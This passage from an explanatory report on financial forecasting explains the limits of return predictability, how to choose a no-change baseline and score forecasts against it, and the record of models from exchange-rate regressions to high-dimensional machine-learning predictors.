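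When the distribution is very lopsided, a forecaster who knows nothing can beat an informed one on the wrong error measure. Gneiting simulated an asset whose value is usually small but sometimes jumps, and compared three forecasters over 100,000 days. A "statistician" knew the process and always forecast the true conditional mean, an "optimist" always forecast 5, and a "pessimist" always forecast 0.05. The statistician had the lowest squared error, at 5.07, against 7.61 for the pessimist and 22.73 for the optimist. But the pessimist had the lowest absolute error, at 0.96 against the statistician's 0.97. The statistician could have scored 0.86 by forecasting the median, which in this process is less than half the mean.

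Gneiting concludes that anyone who asks for a forecast should either name the measure of error in advance or ask for a specific quantity, such as the mean. The simulated asset's distribution of possible prices is far more lopsided than a share's over a day, but the advice matters for volatile assets and long horizons.

### The ceiling on R²

How much could a better model improve on a constant forecast? Let r be the return over the next period. Its total variance splits into two parts:

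Var(r) = Var( E[r | I(t)] ) + E[ Var(r | I(t)) ].

The last term is the expected squared error of the best possible forecast. A forecast that always gives the long-run mean return has a squared error of Var(r). R² is the proportion by which a model reduces that error, so, as Noguer i Alonso and Pereira Franklin show, its highest possible value is

R²max = Var( E[r | I(t)] ) / Var(r).

No model, however flexible, can exceed this ceiling without more information. If the price is a martingale, the expected return is always zero, so the ceiling is zero too. The predictable fraction in the earlier example of Sims's theorem is the same ratio.

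A signal can be valuable to a trader even when the ceiling on R² is low. Suppose a signal puts tomorrow's expected return at +0.1 per cent on half of all days and −0.1 per cent on the other half, while the unpredictable part of the return has a standard deviation of 1 per cent. The ceiling is then 0.01 / 1.01, or about 1 per cent. A forecaster who used the signal perfectly would cut the root-mean-square error by only half a per cent. But if the unpredictable part is normally distributed, the signal gets the direction right on 54 per cent of days, and someone who traded on it would gain 0.1 per cent a day on average, or about 25 per cent a year before costs. According to Noguer i Alonso and Pereira Franklin, studies that predict the returns of many shares typically report an out-of-sample R² below 1 per cent.

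Economic theory also limits how predictable returns can be, because a model of risk restricts how much expected returns can vary. Huang and Zhou (2017), in *Upper Bounds on Return Predictability*, derived two such limits and found that regressions on US data had an R² significantly above them. Either the standard models leave out something about risk, or part of the measured predictability is not a reward for risk.

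### When the drift matters

The flat forecast leaves out drift, and the cost of doing so depends on the horizon. Suppose that an asset has a drift of μ and a volatility of σ per year, and that returns add up rather than compound, to keep the arithmetic simple. Over v years, a forecast that includes the true drift has an expected squared error of σ²v, which comes entirely from surprises. The flat forecast also misses the drift of μv, so its expected squared error is σ²v + μ²v². Leaving out the drift therefore raises squared error by a proportion of

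μ²v / σ².

For a drift of 6 per cent and a volatility of 16 per cent, this is 0.14 times the number of years.

| Horizon | Drift | Standard deviation of surprises | Rise in squared error from ignoring drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trading day | 0.02% | 1.0% | 0.06% |
| One month | 0.5% | 4.6% | 1.2% |
| One year | 6% | 16% | 14% |
| Ten years | 60% | 51% | 141% |

Over a day, forecasting today's price instead of including the correct drift adds far too little error to notice in any realistic sample. Over a year, it raises the squared error by 14 per cent and the typical error by about 7 per cent, which is worth avoiding. Over ten years, it more than doubles the squared error.

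### How many years it takes to measure the drift

A forecaster has to estimate the drift before adding it, and this is much harder than estimating volatility. Merton (1980), in *On Estimating the Expected Return on the Market*, explains why. The natural estimate of the yearly drift in the log price is the sum of all the log returns divided by the number of years T. But the sum of the log returns from one date to another is just the change in the log price between them, so the estimate is

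(ln P(T) − ln P(0)) / T.

The estimate of drift in the log price depends only on the first and last prices, so its standard error is σ/√T even if the forecaster records prices daily or hourly.

Volatility can be estimated more precisely than drift because its estimate uses the size of every step. If returns are normal and volatility is constant at 16 per cent, a year of daily data gives a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points for the volatility and 16 percentage points for the drift. Merton calculates that switching from yearly to daily data makes the estimate of the variance about nineteen times as precise. This gain is limited because the last recorded price of a share may come from a trade hours before the close, and such timing errors matter more at shorter intervals.

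With a volatility of 16 per cent, the standard error of the estimated drift after T years is 16/√T per cent. An estimate of 6 per cent lies two standard errors from zero when the standard error is 3 per cent, which takes about 28 years of data. But even if the true drift is 6 per cent, the estimate from 28 years of data will fall below 6 per cent about half the time, and so miss the two-standard-error mark. By a formula in Noguer i Alonso, an 80 per cent chance of detecting the drift at the usual 5 per cent significance level requires about 56 years.

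Expected returns are harder to estimate for individual shares, which are more volatile than the market. At a volatility of 32 per cent, the 28 years required rise to 114, longer than most companies last. *Unrealistic Expectations* (Das and Ostrov, 2024) concludes that returns alone cannot determine a share's expected return with useful precision in any reasonable time.

These calculations also assume that drift and volatility stay constant for decades. In Merton's data on the American market from 1926 to 1978, the average variance in 1930–34 was more than four times that of the preceding four years. Volatility averaged 20.4 per cent over the whole period, which implies a standard error of 2.8 percentage points for the drift even after 52 years. Merton also compared two estimates of the average return above the interest rate, both of which assumed that the true value was constant. The plain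 average differed by 2.2 percentage points a year from an estimate that gave less weight to turbulent months.

A drift estimate can improve forecasts long before it is statistically significant. Including a drift estimated from T years of data adds σ²v²/T to the expected squared error at horizon v, while omitting the drift adds μ²v². Including the estimate therefore gives a lower expected error at any horizon when T exceeds σ²/μ². With an annual drift of 6 per cent and volatility of 16 per cent, this takes about seven years of data. With a drift of 1 per cent and the same volatility, it takes 256 years.

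The forecaster does not know in advance which case applies, so the decision must rest partly on theory. For a broad share index, the risk premium is a good reason to expect a positive drift, and Merton recommends ruling out negative premiums in the estimate. For a currency, there is usually no such reason. In the euro data from Duke University's notes, the average daily change was only a tenth of its standard error, and the notes recommend a model with no drift.

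### Models that reproduce noise

Estimating a drift adds one source of error, but a flexible model estimates thousands of quantities, and when prices contain almost no predictable pattern, most of what it fits is noise. Andreoletti calculates the added error for an extreme case, a nearest-neighbour predictor. This predictor finds the stretch of prices in the training data most like the current one and uses the prices that followed it as the forecast.

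If the price is a martingale, the prices that followed the old stretch were the flat path plus noise. Suppose the old stretch ended at exactly today's price. The forecast error is then the new noise minus the old noise. The two are independent, so their variances add. With noise of variance σ² at each of H dates, the expected squared error is 2Hσ², twice that of the flat forecast. If the old stretch ended at a different price, the expected squared error is larger.

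Andreoletti compares this with a one-parameter benchmark that multiplies the latest price by a constant estimated from the data. Its expected squared error is Hσ² plus a term inversely proportional to the number of training examples. The nearest-neighbour predictor gets no such benefit from more data, because it always copies the noise of a single episode. Averaging the k most similar episodes would reduce the penalty from 100 per cent to 100/k per cent, or 10 per cent for ten episodes.

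Andreoletti then tested PatchTST on the euro-dollar exchange rate. PatchTST is a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, and it processes a series in short segments. The data were prices at 30-second intervals on 1,159 afternoons between the end of 2020 and July 2025. For each afternoon, the model received 451 prices and predicted the next 30, which covered 15 minutes. Andreoletti trained it on the first 811 afternoons and tested it on the last 233 or so. PatchTST's average squared error was 1.71 times that of the one-parameter benchmark, and its error was larger on 92 per cent of the test afternoons.

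This fits the idea that the model reproduced noise, as does Andreoletti's remark that larger versions did worse in preliminary runs. But the proof covers only nearest-neighbour predictors. A large network can imitate one, but training may not lead it to do so. The experiment also doesn't show where the extra error came from, and a model could also score badly because it failed to start its forecasts at the latest price. In addition, 811 examples is very few for a transformer.

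Andreoletti also gives a contrasting result, in which a flexible model's error approaches that of the flat forecast as the amount of data grows. This result assumes that training error becomes a reliable guide to true error for every function the model can represent. Nearest-neighbour functions break this assumption because they fit the training data perfectly but do badly on new data. Which result better describes a real transformer depends on how far its training keeps it from memorising. The tests of other models later in this report are therefore better evidence than either theorem.

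### Whether a poor score proves a low ceiling

If flexible models add their own noise, a bad result could hide a real pattern. In *Limits To (Machine) Learning*, Chen, Kelly and Malamud (2025) try to correct for this. They consider models whose forecast is a weighted sum of past outcomes, with weights that depend only on the predictors. Noise in the past outcomes enters the forecast through these weights. Let L be the sum of the squared weights, averaged over the test forecasts. If the unpredictable part of returns has variance σ², the model's squared error is at least (1 + L)σ² in large samples. The nearest-neighbour predictor puts a weight of one on a single past outcome, so L = 1 and the error at least doubles, as Andreoletti found.

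Dividing by the total variance and rearranging gives a lower limit on the true ceiling:

R²max ≥ (R² + L) / (1 + L),

where R² is the model's own out-of-sample score. A nearest-neighbour model facing pure noise should score −1, which gives a limit of zero. If it scores −0.9, it has done better than its own noise allows, and the limit is 0.1 / 2, or 5 per cent.

Chen and colleagues applied this to monthly returns on the American share market, training on 1933–89 and testing on 1990–2024. Their models used up to 20,000 random transformations of a standard set of financial series. The lower limit on the true R² was 9 per cent with one type of transformation and 19 per cent with another, while the best model they tried achieved 2 per cent. In updated slides with the same title, Chen, Kelly and Malamud (2026) put the limits at 6 and 20 per cent and the best model at 3 per cent. If these limits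 are right, monthly returns are far from a martingale, but the pattern is too complex to learn from the available history.

Bryzgalova (2026), in a conference discussion also titled *Limits To (Machine) Learning*, shows that estimates of the limit are fragile. In these models L is typically between 1 and 3 and R² is almost as far below zero, so the limit depends on a small difference between two large quantities. With L = 2 and R² = −1.7 the limit is 10 per cent, but if R² falls to −1.8 the limit drops to 6.7 per cent. The result also changes with the type of transformation and the random numbers behind it. For the variance of share returns, the limit is 17 per cent with one type and zero with the other.

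The data preparation also matters. Chen and colleagues cap any monthly value more than three standard deviations from its recent average, and Bryzgalova finds that this affects 25 months of returns, including October 1987 and several months of the 2008 crisis. Chen and colleagues also report the highest limit across models of many sizes, so their stated 95 per cent confidence level is too high.

The method has had some success with the Treasury bill rate. For movements that the rate's previous value does not explain, the limit was 10 per cent, and the best model reached it. No model has come close to the limit for share returns, and forecasters can use a pattern only after a model has learned it.

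## Choosing the right no-change baseline and scoring against it

A forecast's score depends partly on the baseline. In the earlier example of a share index with a drift of 6 per cent a year, a forecaster who knows only the average return and predicts it every month has an expected R² of 1.2 per cent against a forecast of no change, which is better than many elaborate models achieve. The same forecaster scores zero against a baseline that already includes the average return.

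### The last price, the average return and the futures price

The last price requires no estimation, and it is the right baseline when a forecaster has no good reason to expect drift. For a broad share index, the last price plus the historical mean return is usually harder to beat. For a single share, adding the mean may make the baseline easier to beat. With an annual volatility of 32 per cent, five years of data leave a standard error of 14 percentage points on the yearly drift, so a model can beat this baseline just by forecasting returns close to zero. A model of single shares should therefore be scored against both baselines.

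A forward or futures price is another candidate, because traders set it with the future date in mind. It was the correct forecast in Samuelson's wheat example, where everyone expected the spot price to fall by the harvest. The evidence from real markets is mixed. Kwas and Rubaszek (2021), in *Forecasting Commodity Prices*, compared futures prices with the last price for eight commodities between 2000 and 2021. At a horizon of one year, the futures price had a root-mean-square error 13 per cent lower than the last price for gold and 9 per cent lower for natural gas, but 7 per cent higher for copper. For wheat, its error was 10 per cent higher at six months. Kwas and Rubaszek recommend testing any model of commodity prices against both the futures price and the last price.

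The gold result may owe more to the period than to traders' foresight. Gold is cheap to store, so its futures price normally exceeds the spot price by roughly the interest rate. Using the futures price as a forecast therefore normally means predicting a rise, and gold rose strongly over those two decades.

The ranking can also change as data accumulate. Influential reviews from around 2010 advised against using oil futures as forecasts. Ellwanger and Snudden (2023), in *Futures Prices are Useful Predictors of the Spot Price of Crude Oil*, found that futures were significantly more accurate than the last price at horizons of one to five years whenever the test period ran past 2014. But their data on five-year contracts start in August 2007 and end in January 2021, so they cover fewer than three non-overlapping five-year periods.

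### Currencies and the forward premium puzzle

Theory and experience support different baselines for currencies. Suppose that a euro costs 1.10 dollars and that one-year interest rates are 5 per cent in dollars and 2 per cent in euros. Anyone can borrow dollars, buy euros, deposit them for a year and sell the proceeds forward, so if there is no arbitrage, the forward rate must be 1.10 × 1.05 / 1.02 = 1.132 dollars. If traders are also risk-neutral and know the true probabilities, the forward rate equals the expected exchange rate. The euro should then rise by 2.9 per cent on average to make up for its lower interest rate, so a no-change forecast of 1.10 is too low.

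Researchers test this with a regression. If s is the logarithm of the current rate and f the logarithm of the forward rate,

s(t+1) − s(t) = α + β (f(t) − s(t)) + ε(t+1).

Risk-neutral efficiency implies that α = 0 and β = 1. Kenneth Froot and Richard Thaler reported in 1990 that some 75 published estimates of β averaged −0.88. Currencies with high interest rates had tended to rise when they should have fallen. Economists call this the forward premium puzzle.

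The slope β also determines which baseline forecasts better. If α is zero and x is the forward premium, f − s, the expected change is βx. The current rate misses this change by βx and the forward rate misses it by (1 − β)x, so the current rate is the better forecast whenever β is below one half. If β is −0.88, the premium is 0.25 per cent a month and the exchange rate has a monthly volatility of 3 per cent, the current rate's squared error is about 0.5 per cent above the minimum and the forward rate's is about 2.5 per cent above it. Detecting this difference takes a long history. In 1983 Richard Meese and Kenneth Rogoff found the current rate at least as accurate as the forward rate for the major currencies they examined.

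The forward premium is the sum of the expected change in the exchange rate and a risk premium. Fama showed in 1984 that, if investors make no mistakes, the slope β is below one half exactly when the risk premium varies more than the expected change does. A risk premium that variable is hard to produce with standard models of risk. The low slope may instead arise because investors hold mistaken beliefs, or because they fear a rare collapse that did not happen in the years studied.

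A forecaster can choose a baseline without settling the dispute. A slope of −0.88 would even favour betting against the forward rate, but that requires an estimate of β, which is subject to error, while using the current rate as the baseline requires no estimate.

### Last month's average is the wrong baseline

A forecaster who uses a "no change" baseline must decide which price to hold constant. Economists often forecast an exchange rate's average over a month, because trade and inflation figures also cover whole periods. If the daily rate is a random walk, the right forecast for June's average is the rate on 31 May. May's average is a natural choice but a worse one, because it includes earlier rates that don't help predict June once the 31 May rate is known.

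The size of the mistake follows from a short calculation. Let a month have n trading days, and let each daily step have a variance of 1. News on the first day of June affects almost the whole of June's average, while news on the last day affects only one day in n. Together these surprises give the forecast based on 31 May an expected squared error of

(n + 1)(2n + 1) / 6n,

which is 7.5 for n = 21. May's average misses the same news, and it also differs from the rate on 31 May. That difference adds (n − 1)(2n − 1) / 6n, or 6.5, for a total of 14.0. The last daily rate therefore has a squared error 46 per cent lower and a typical error 27 per cent lower.

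A model can beat a no-change forecast based on last month's average price without predicting anything about the market. Holbrook Working found that when daily prices follow a random walk, successive changes in their averages have a correlation of about 0.25 if each average covers many days. A model can use this correlation to improve on last month's average, but it improves far more by using the last daily price, even when changes in the daily price are completely unpredictable.

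*Forecasts of Period-average Exchange Rates* (McCarthy and Snudden 2025), a Reserve Bank of Australia discussion paper, measured how much the choice of no-change benchmark matters. Its literature survey found 19 papers that forecast period averages of effective exchange rates and 18 that did so for bilateral rates. All of them used the previous period's average as the no-change benchmark.

McCarthy and Snudden then built a daily dataset and tested forecasts for 83 countries, made at the end of each month from January 2004 to September 2022. Each forecast used only the data available on its date, with at least ten years for estimation. The models were simple regressions of the exchange rate on its own past value, with monthly averages, end-of-month rates or daily rates as inputs.

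The tests covered four kinds of exchange rate. A bilateral rate compares two currencies, and an effective rate is a trade-weighted average of a currency's value against those of its trading partners. The real version of each adjusts for consumer prices. The first column of figures shows the typical error of the last daily rate divided by that of last month's average, for the median country. The other two columns show the percentage of countries in which a model significantly beat each baseline one month ahead, using whichever of six forecasting methods did best.

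| Exchange rate | Error of last daily rate relative to last month's average | Models beat last month's average | Models beat last daily rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal bilateral | 0.76 | up to 80% | up to 4% |
| Real bilateral | 0.87 | up to 81% | up to 31% |
| Nominal effective | 0.96 | up to 54% | up to 37% |
| Real effective | 0.97 | up to 65% | up to 56% |

For a simulated random walk, McCarthy and Snudden obtained an error ratio of 0.73, as the calculation above predicts. (Their text describes the gain as 17 per cent, but a ratio of 0.73 is a gain of 27 per cent.) For nominal bilateral rates, the best models had a median ratio of 0.76, close to the simulated result and the same as the ratio for the last daily rate, so their apparent skill came entirely from using a recent price. A model beat the right baseline in 4 per cent of countries, or about three out of 83, which chance could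 easily produce.

The wrong baseline makes only some models look better than they are. Models that used monthly averages as inputs beat last month's average for only 3 per cent of countries on nominal bilateral exchange rates, because both forecasts discard the latest price. The older papers also used averages as inputs, so their positive results need retesting, but averaging does not explain all of them.

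The finding for real effective rates is harder to dismiss, since 56 per cent is far more than expected by chance. A different rule for choosing how many past values to include in the model gave 59 per cent. The figure for countries with floating currencies was 44 per cent, though judging by the percentages, this group probably had fewer than ten members. The gains are also small. One month ahead, the best model's median error was about 2 per cent below that of the last daily rate, and at two and three years the models did worse than last month's average.

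This finding also does not conflict with the martingale model of traded prices. Nobody can buy a real effective exchange rate, which combines many currencies with consumer price indices that statistical offices publish late, so traders cannot directly compete away a pattern in the index.

### Scores and tests on four forecasts

Once the baseline is settled, the remaining choice is how to compare errors. The example below uses a flat forecast and a model over four days.

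| Day | Actual change | Model's forecast | Squared error, flat | Squared error, model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2 | +1 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | −1 | +1 | 1 | 4 | −3 |
| 3 | +1 | +1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | −2 | −1 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Mean | | | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1 |

The relative squared error is the model's mean squared error divided by the baseline's, here 1.5 / 2.5 = 0.6. The out-of-sample R² is one minus this ratio, or 40 per cent. Many papers instead report the ratio of root-mean-square errors, here √0.6 ≈ 0.77.

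The mean absolute scaled error (MASE) divides the model's mean absolute error by the mean absolute one-step change in the training data. The model's mean absolute error here is 1, so if the average daily change in the training data was 1.25, its MASE is 0.8. Because the scale comes from an earlier period, a MASE below one doesn't necessarily mean that the model beat the flat forecast over the test period, though people often read it that way. In these four days the flat forecast has a mean absolute error of 1.5 and a MASE of 1.2, so a model with a MASE of 1.1 would still beat it. For a random walk, the flat forecast's MASE also grows with the horizon, reaching about √10, or 3.2, at ten days ahead.

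Directional accuracy is the fraction of forecasts with the right sign. Fifty per cent is the wrong standard when prices drift, because a forecast that always points upwards will score well in any long rise. In Kwas and Rubaszek's data, the gold futures price predicted the direction of the one-year change 74 per cent of the time, but they could not compute their test of directional skill for it, because the test does not work when every forecast points the same way.

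The Diebold–Mariano test checks whether the average difference in squared error could be due to chance by dividing the mean difference by its standard error. The four differences have a mean of 1 and a standard error of 1.41, so the statistic is 0.71. This is far below the usual threshold of 1.96, so an R² of 40 per cent on four days is no evidence of skill. When forecasts are made several periods ahead, their errors overlap, and the standard error must allow for that.

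This test is too strict if the question is whether a predictor contains any information. If the price is a martingale, the true coefficients are zero, but a model that includes the flat forecast as a special case still has to estimate them, and the estimation noise raises its expected error above the baseline's. The Clark–West test corrects for this by adding the squared gap between the two forecasts to each difference in squared error. In the example every gap is 1, so the mean rises to 2 and the statistic to 1.41, which is still below the one-sided threshold of 1.64.

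With a flat baseline, the corrected difference simplifies to twice the product of the actual and forecast changes. The Clark–West test therefore checks whether trading in proportion to the forecasts would have made money on average, before costs. A model can pass the test and still have a negative R² if its forecasts are in the right direction but too large.

Zhang (2026), in *A Quadratic Link between Out-of-Sample R2 and Directional Accuracy*, shows how far the two kinds of score can diverge. If a forecaster gets the direction right with probability p, and is no more likely to be right about large moves than small ones, the best achievable R² is

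κ(2p − 1)²,

where κ depends on the shape of the distribution and is about 0.55 for daily returns on the S&P 500 index of American shares. An accuracy of 55 per cent then gives an R² of only 0.55 per cent. That assumes forecasts of the right size. If the same forecaster always predicted a move as large as the average one, the R² would be about −44 per cent.

The assumption about large moves matters because directional accuracy alone does not determine R². In the earlier example, where a signal shifted the mean of a normally distributed return, the signal was right more often on large moves than on small ones. It was right on 54 per cent of days overall and had an R² of 1 per cent, whereas Zhang's formula, with the normal value of κ, would give 0.4 per cent.

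### What a monthly R² below 1 per cent is worth

*Predicting Excess Stock Returns Out of Sample* (Campbell and Thompson, 2008) tested whether regressions could forecast S&P 500 returns better than the historical mean return. Amit Goyal and Ivo Welch had found that they almost never did. The test forecasts began in 1927, or later for predictors with shorter histories, and ended in 2005. The regression coefficients for each forecast were estimated only from earlier data, and the historical mean used returns back to 1871.

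Unrestricted regressions gave mixed results, partly because short samples can produce absurd coefficients. In the early 1930s share prices were very low relative to earnings, which should have pointed to high returns, but the estimated coefficient was negative and the regression forecast a loss. Campbell and Thompson set coefficients with the wrong sign to zero, along with any negative forecast of the risk premium. These restrictions almost always raised the out-of-sample R² and never lowered it. The resulting R² values were positive for many predictors but small.

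A small R² can still be valuable because the risk premium itself is small relative to monthly noise. Let S be the monthly Sharpe ratio, the expected return above the interest rate divided by its standard deviation. An investor who dislikes variance, with risk aversion γ, earns an average of S²/γ above the interest rate by holding a constant proportion of wealth in shares. If the investor adjusts that proportion to a signal with a known R², the average becomes

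(S² + R²) / (γ(1 − R²)).

The proportional gain is therefore roughly R²/S². With a premium of 6 per cent and a volatility of 16 per cent a year, the monthly S² is only 0.0117. An R² of 0.5 per cent then raises the average excess return by 43 per cent, which for γ = 3 is a rise from 4.7 to 6.7 per cent a year.

About half of the extra two points compensates for extra risk, so the signal is worth roughly one point a year to this investor. Using it would require uncomfortably large swings in the holding of shares, from about 27 per cent of wealth when the signal is one standard deviation below its mean to about 130 per cent when it is one above. The calculation also leaves out trading costs and any error in the coefficients. In *Predicting the Equity Premium Out of Sample*, an earlier version of the paper, Campbell and Thompson also show that a genuine predictor is quite likely to do badly out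 of sample for long periods.

### The best of many models

When true effects are this small, a search through many models will find false ones more easily. A single useless model has a 5 per cent chance of a t-statistic beyond ±1.96. Among 100 independent useless models, the chance that at least one passes is 99.4 per cent. Nikolopoulos (2026), in *Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning*, gives an approximation for the largest of K such statistics, ignoring sign:

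√(2 ln 2K).

For K = 100 this is 3.3. The approximation is too high, but even the exact average, about 2.75, would look convincing to a reader who saw only the best model. If the K models are similar, their errors are correlated, so they count as fewer than K independent models.

Halbert White's Reality Check (2000) and Peter Hansen's test of superior predictive ability (2005) adjust for picking the best of many models. Both compare the winner's advantage over the baseline with the advantage the best of those models would show by luck. Both tests require a full list of the models tried. Nikolopoulos objects that in machine learning nobody may know how many models were tried, since software tries many settings automatically and researchers drop failures along the way.

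Nikolopoulos proposes running the entire procedure, including the search, on artificial prices with no predictable returns. If the results still show significant skill on later data, the procedure is faulty. A simpler protection is to choose the model on one period and test it once on a later one, because luck in the first period doesn't help the model in the second. This no longer works if the researcher sees a poor result and tries another model.

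### Leakage and pretrained models

Testing on later data works only if no information from that period went into the model. Nikolopoulos describes several common leaks. A researcher may scale the inputs using averages from the whole sample, or include only companies that survived to the end. Shuffling the dates before splitting the data lets a model train on days that come after the ones it must predict. Even careful work can contain a mild leak. Campbell and Thompson judged whether a coefficient had the wrong sign partly from full-sample estimates, which an investor in 1930 did not have.

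Developers fit pretrained models to large collections of time series or text, which may leak information from the test period before the researcher begins. If the collection runs to 2024 and the test covers 2020, the model's parameters may already reflect the prices it is supposed to forecast, and withholding those prices from the input does not help. This can happen even if the training data exclude the series being forecast. Share prices fell almost everywhere in March 2020, so data on one country's index are informative about another's, and news articles from later that year describe the crash.

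The safest test uses only prices from after the training data end. Researchers can also compare scores before and after that date, although a sharp drop might reflect a leak or a change in the market. The period after that date is usually short, however. A t-statistic of 2 requires roughly 4/R² independent observations, which is 800 months for an R² of 0.5 per cent, or 4,000 trading days for 0.1 per cent. Testing on many shares at once helps less than testing on the same number of independent shares would, because shares tend to rise and fall together.

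## How forecasting models have fared against the baseline

In 1983 Richard Meese and Kenneth Rogoff compared the leading economic models of exchange rates with a forecast of no change. In these models, the dollar's value against the mark, the yen and the pound depended on differences between countries in money supply, national income and interest rates, and in one case on trade balances as well. Meese and Rogoff re-estimated each model every month on past data and forecast up to a year ahead, from late 1976 to mid-1981. For money and income over the forecast period, they used the actual values, which no real forecaster could have known. The models still did not reliably beat the no-change forecast. For the pound a year ahead, the typical error was about 10 per cent for the no-change forecast and about 14 per cent for the economic models.

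Charles Engel and Kenneth West showed in 2005 that a model can be right about what moves a currency and still be nearly useless for forecasting it. Let f(t) combine money, income and the other causes, and let s(t) be the logarithm of the exchange rate. If traders look ahead,

s(t) = (1 − b) ( f(t) + b E[f(t+1) | I(t)] + b² E[f(t+2) | I(t)] + … ),

where b is a discount factor just below one. Suppose that b is 0.97 a month and that, on average, half of one month's change in f carries over into the next month's change. A forecaster can then predict 25 per cent of the variance of changes in f, but only 0.03 per cent of the variance of changes in the exchange rate, because the rate has already moved in response to what traders expect.

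This does not explain why the models failed even when given the later values of money and income, which should have reflected the news that moved the exchange rate. Either the models had the wrong variables or unstable coefficients, or exchange rates were responding to news about a more distant future.

### Forty-six predictors of the stock market

*A Comprehensive 2022 Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction* (Goyal, Welch and Zafirov, 2024) re-examined 29 predictors for the American stock market, taken from 26 papers published after 2008, along with 17 older ones, using data to the end of 2021. An in-sample test fits a regression to the whole history and checks whether the predictor's coefficient differs significantly from zero. An out-of-sample test compares forecasts made only from earlier data with a baseline forecast, the average return up to each date.

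The samples included the years in which the original researchers had found the patterns, which should have favoured the predictors. But more than a third of the 29 newer predictors were no longer significant in-sample, and half of the rest forecast poorly out-of-sample, so at most about ten passed both tests.

The results below come from *A Comprehensive Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction II* by Welch, Goyal and Zafirov, an earlier version with data to 2020. Where a row has two figures, they are for two annual versions of the same predictor.

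| Predictor | Interval | In-sample t-statistic | Out-of-sample R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company investment relative to capital | Quarterly | −3.4 | 2.3% |
| Accounting accruals | Annual | 3.0 and 2.7 | 16.7% and 12.5% |
| Consumption growth late in the year | Annual | −1.8 and −3.4 | 6.9% and 4.9% |
| Treasury bill rate | Monthly | −1.7 | 0.1% |
| Valuation ratios of many shares combined | Monthly | 3.4 | −2.2% |
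| Investor sentiment | Monthly | 2.7 | −1.2% |
| Consumption relative to wealth and income | Quarterly | 0.5 | −11.6% |

The first four predictors passed both tests, though the Treasury bill rate barely did. Investor sentiment and the combined valuation ratios each have a clearly significant coefficient over the whole history, but a forecaster who had to estimate that coefficient from the data available at the time would have done better by predicting the average return. Only 16 of the 54 results on the list, which includes some predictors more than once, have a positive out-of-sample R².

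The surviving predictors also call for some caution. Among 46 useless predictors, about two would pass a single test at the 5 per cent level by luck. The largest R² values also come from annual forecasts, which provide only one observation per year of history. Investment relative to capital is more credible than its t-statistic alone would make it, because companies should invest more when investors require low returns. But the same reasoning suggests that this predictor tracks a changing risk premium.

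### Twelve thousand features and twelve months of data

Malamud, Kelly and Zhou (2024), in *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction*, argued that simple regressions like these severely understate how predictable returns are, and that a model should have more parameters than observations. Their design, as Kelly (2025) describes it in *The Virtue of Complexity*, starts with 15 monthly series, made up of 14 standard predictors, such as dividend yields and interest rates, and the market's latest return. It takes the sine or cosine of a randomly weighted sum of the 15 series, and repeats this with new random weights to produce up to 12,000 "features". A linear regression on these features then forecasts next month's return on the American market, using only the latest 12 months of data.

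With 12,000 coefficients and 12 observations, infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the training data perfectly. The researchers used the set with the smallest sum of squares, or added a penalty that shrank the coefficients further. They then sized their market position in proportion to each forecast. On data from 1926 to 2020, the largest models had an annual Sharpe ratio of about 0.4. Their alpha, the average return that market exposure does not explain, had a t-statistic of 2.9. The Sharpe ratio kept rising as the researchers added features.

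A model's accuracy can improve with size even when it has nothing to find. Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction*, apply a known result for features that are uncorrelated and useless. If there are γ features per observation, with γ above one, the smallest perfect fit has a squared error above the minimum by a proportion of

1 / (γ − 1).

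This is 100 per cent for γ = 2, 11 per cent for γ = 10 and 0.1 per cent for γ = 1,000. With more features, the regression can fit the same noise with smaller coefficients, so its forecasts shrink towards the average return. The falling error is therefore not evidence of a signal, although it doesn't explain why the trading strategy made money.

Nagel (2025), in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, offers an explanation. The forecast is a weighted sum of the 12 returns in the training window, and a month gets more weight if its predictors resembled today's. When there are thousands of features, the similarity between today's predictors x(t) and those of k months ago is approximately

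exp( −2 ‖x(t) − x(t−k)‖² ),

where ‖x(t) − x(t−k)‖ is the distance between the two sets of 15 values. The exact weights also depend on how much the past months resemble one another, and on a rescaling of the features.

Dividend yields and interest rates change slowly, so the most similar month is usually the latest one. If last month's predictors are a distance of 0.3 from the current ones and those of six months ago are a distance of 1, the similarities are 0.84 and 0.14. The forecast therefore relies mostly on recent returns, and trading on it is a momentum strategy, which buys after the market has risen. If the predictors become twice as volatile, the distances double and the similarities fall to 0.49 and 0.0003, so the strategy takes smaller positions in turbulent times. Nagel describes the result as volatility-timed momentum.

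Nagel built a simple imitation of the large model. It takes a weighted sum of the past 12 returns, with weights that decline linearly from 12/78 to 1/78, and divides the sum by the average variance of the predictors. The imitation's alpha had a t-statistic of 3.7, against 2.4 for the large model in the same test. Nagel forecast returns without first dividing them by their recent volatility, which lowers the large model's figure slightly. Controlling for the imitation cut the large model's alpha by about two thirds and its t-statistic to 0.9.

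### The artificial-reversal test and the reply

The large model could still have discovered from the data that momentum was profitable. To check, Nagel gave it returns for which momentum loses money. With r(t) as the actual market return and ξ(t) as random noise with a standard deviation of 10 per cent a month, the artificial return was

r(t) + ξ(t) − 0.2 ξ(t−1) − 0.2 ξ(t−2).

In Nagel's modified data, a positive shock in one month lowers returns in the next two. A regression that learned from these data should predict reversals, or at least stop predicting momentum. The large model still put positive weights on recent returns, because its weights depend only on the predictors, which Nagel had not changed. It lost money, with a t-statistic of −1.8 on its alpha.

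The added noise is roughly twice as volatile as the market, so no method could learn much about the reversals from 12 months of data. But Nagel's objection to the original result is also that 12 months of data is too little to learn much from. The same regression could use several decades of data to average the returns that followed distant months resembling today, whereas a 12-month window leaves it little to average except recent returns.

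Kelly and Malamud (2025), in *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity*, reply that the recent challenges have little bearing on the original theory or findings. *Virtue of Complexity* (2025), a set of slides from Seoul National University, summarises their answers to Nagel:

- Artificial predictors that are as persistent as the real ones but unrelated to returns lose their forecasting power, so persistence alone cannot explain the results.
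- If a researcher changes the returns but not the predictors, the model naturally fails to find a link between them.
- Nagel's simple strategy is a "distillation" of the large model.

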